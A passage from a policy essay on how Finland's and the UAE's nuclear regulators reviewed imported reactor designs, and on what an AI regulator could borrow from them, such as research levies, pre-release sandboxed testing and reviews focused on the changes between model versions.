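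Finnish politicians do think regulation was part of the problem. The speech presenting the new Act to the Eduskunta in March 2026 described designing a plant to Finnish-only rules as a major risk to cost and schedule. The Act makes it easier to reuse a foreign design, and STUK is replacing many of its detailed rules with more general ones. STUK (2025) observed in its opinion on the draft that it would have fewer matters to approve and fewer mandatory checkpoints. General rules are cheaper for vendors, but they require more judgement from the regulator, because officials can no longer just compare a design with a detailed requirement. Finland can take the risk of relying on that judgement because it has spent decades training people to exercise it.

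### How FANR used the Korean review

The UAE had no such people in 2009. Its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) appointed William Travers, formerly the top staff official at the US nuclear regulator, as its first director general. The state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) wanted to build South Korea's APR-1400, which Korean regulators had certified in May 2003, according to World Nuclear News' *Operating permit granted for Shin Hanul 1*. South Korea was already building two APR-1400s, Shin-Kori 3 and 4, which became the reference plant for the four at Barakah, on the Gulf coast.

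ENEC's preliminary safety report for the first two units ran to 9,000 pages. Viktorsson (2012), in *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE*, explains how a new agency dealt with it. FANR started from the Korean regulator's safety evaluations and did its own review where:

- the foreign assessment could not show that the plant met the UAE's requirements;
- the design for the UAE differed from the one Korea had approved;
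- the site had characteristics unique to the UAE;
- operating experience since the Korean approval raised new questions.

FANR also hired three technical support organisations from the United States and Europe, but its own staff made the regulatory decisions. Much of their work concerned the site, since conditions on a desert coast differ from those at the Korean site. The fourth condition also applied after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, when FANR told ENEC to reassess the design using the specification for the EU's "stress tests" of nuclear plants. ENEC committed to changes similar to those at the Korean plant, including waterproof doors, longer-lasting batteries and connections for pumping in water from outside. FANR's board approved construction in July 2012, about a year and a half after FANR set its licensing plan.

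Basing a review on differences is efficient, but a regulator may overlook a change that the vendor plays down, as EASA did with MCAS. FANR was two steps removed from the design because ENEC had delegated much of the quality assurance to its Korean contractor, KEPCO, and the contractor's side could approve design changes. Inspections reduced this risk somewhat. In 2012, FANR had carried out 11 inspections at the site, 3 at suppliers and 2 of ENEC's management by October. They produced 46 findings, 19 of which concerned suppliers. Most of the findings had little effect on safety.

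Inspecting suppliers was a wise use of a small staff. In 2013 Korean investigators found that companies had forged test certificates for reactor parts, and the operator had to replace control cables at Shin-Kori 3 and 4. The Korean safety evaluation FANR relied on could have been sound about the design without detecting such parts. The Gambian agency had the same problem with syrups from a factory whose certificate was in order.

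### From foreign experts to Emirati staff

FANR depended heavily on foreigners at first. In 2012 it had 12 inspectors, and its inspection teams also drew on consultants from the support organisations and on observers and consultants from the Korean regulator. The Koreans knew the reactor best, but they were unlikely to be its toughest critics because their agency had approved it. The American and European consultants had no stake of that kind in the design.

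FANR trained its own inspectors and made them pass a qualification exam. The four identical reactors provided excellent training, because staff who had assisted on the first could take on more of the second. The hardest review was for unit 1's operating licence, which had a 14,000-page application. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence* reports that FANR carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information. By the time FANR licensed unit 4, Emiratis made up 90% of the review team, according to World Nuclear News' *Fourth Barakah unit receives operating licence*.

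The 90% figure is impressive, but it comes from FANR's director general and covers only one team. The fourth copy of a reactor is also the easiest to review. A better test will come when FANR has to judge a different design or a serious fault that Korea has not already analysed.

Barakah's first unit was also late, though by much less than Olkiluoto 3. ENEC had planned to start commercial operation in 2017, but FANR did not issue the operating licence until February 2020. NucNet's *UAE regulator conducting rigorous and stringent reviews* (2020) attributes the delay partly to lessons from Shin-Kori 3 and partly to the time needed to ensure the plant's staff were ready.

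Money doesn't solve FANR's lack of detachment from the programme it regulates. The UAE's government owns the plant, appointed the regulator and wanted the programme to succeed, so importing a reactor did not give FANR the detachment that regulators of foreign technology sometimes have. Relations with Korea, the vendor's country, are also close. The Korea Times' *UAE eyes closer ties with Korea beyond Barakah nuclear plant* (2025) reports that Christer Viktorsson, who became director general after Travers, wants to extend cooperation with Korea to small reactors and AI.

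The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some outside scrutiny by sending teams of experienced regulators to examine national nuclear authorities. One team visited FANR in December 2011, before the first construction licence, and FANR also asked the IAEA to review the evaluation of the Barakah site. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Finland* (2012) covers a visit to STUK in October 2012, and Finland planned to use the results to improve its guidance. These teams examine laws, staffing and procedures but do not repeat the assessment of a particular reactor, so a favourable review is evidence that the regulator is well organised but not that it has judged the design correctly.

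### Applying the research levy to AI

The levy is the easiest part of the Finnish system to copy. Charging Alphabet 0.01% of its turnover would raise more than €30 million a year, four times what SAFER2028 receives from Finnish plant owners. The EU already charges the largest online platforms a fee to cover their supervision under the Digital Services Act. A Finnish-style levy would instead pay universities and research institutes to study frontier models. The AI Office could draw on their staff, who would not be subject to the Commission's pay scales and citizenship rule. The rate could be higher for a model built in an unfamiliar way, following the example of the new Finnish Act.

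Washington would probably object to the levy, as it has to other EU charges on American companies. A small country would have the more basic problem of collecting it. The companies that pay Finland's levy are Finnish, even though their reactors are foreign. TVO and ENEC each hold a licence, own assets that they cannot move, and answer to the local regulator for what their foreign suppliers do. An AI developer can serve customers in Helsinki from California without any such local company. Norway could not easily make OpenAI pay, but it could fund equally useful researchers with €7.5 million a year from ordinary taxation.

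### Prior approval and the pace of change

The local owner also gives a nuclear regulator leverage. ENEC could not load fuel until FANR was satisfied, so it had a strong incentive to get answers to FANR's 2,000 questions from its Korean contractor. The AI Office asks its questions after a model is released, so it has to threaten a fine or a recall instead.

UAE law also requires a licence for commissioning, the stage when engineers test a finished plant. At Olkiluoto, engineers tested the pipes hot before they loaded the fuel, so the vibration appeared when it could not cause a radioactive release. AI developers could likewise use a sealed system to test a model's ability to attack networks before giving it internet access. A regulator could require this, though the AI Act's exemption for testing before release would limit the AI Office's power to do so.

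Full licensing on the nuclear pattern would be far too slow for AI. FANR took about five years to review the operating licence for Barakah's first unit. The APR-1400 has a design life of 60 years, and Korea, which certified the design in 2003, plans to complete two more units in 2032 and 2033, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction permit granted for new Korean APR1400 units*. An engineer who learned the design at Barakah in 2012 could use that knowledge for a whole career. Anthropic, by contrast, went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months.

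A regulator might save time by borrowing FANR's method, reviewing one model thoroughly and then doing shorter reviews of the changes in each new version. FANR's four conditions translate fairly well to AI. The "site" could be the country's languages and public services, and the operating experience could be the incidents since the first review. But versions of a model differ much more than versions of a reactor. One OpenAI model never took over AISI's hardest simulated network, and a later one did so in almost every attempt. Someone would therefore have to repeat the dangerous-capability tests on every major version, whatever the developer reported about the changes.

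The method also needs a foreign review to start from, and the US government does not publish, for each frontier model, a safety evaluation that another country could adopt. Even where reviews exist, sharing them takes preparation. IAEA's *Guidelines for Documenting Leveraged Information* advises nuclear regulators to agree in advance which licensing steps they will share, and to make sure the agreement covers commercial secrets and export-controlled information. Regulators can also do some of the work jointly before any company applies for a licence. The Finnish, French and Czech regulators did this when they assessed the safety of small reactor designs (STUK, 2023).

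STUK learned at Olkiluoto which suppliers reported their mistakes, how they supervised their subcontractors and how they reacted when an inspector objected. An AI regulator could learn the same things about a developer, and most of that knowledge would still be useful after the developer had replaced its model. To learn them, its inspectors would have to visit the developer regularly, as STUK's inspectors visited Olkiluoto for 18 years.
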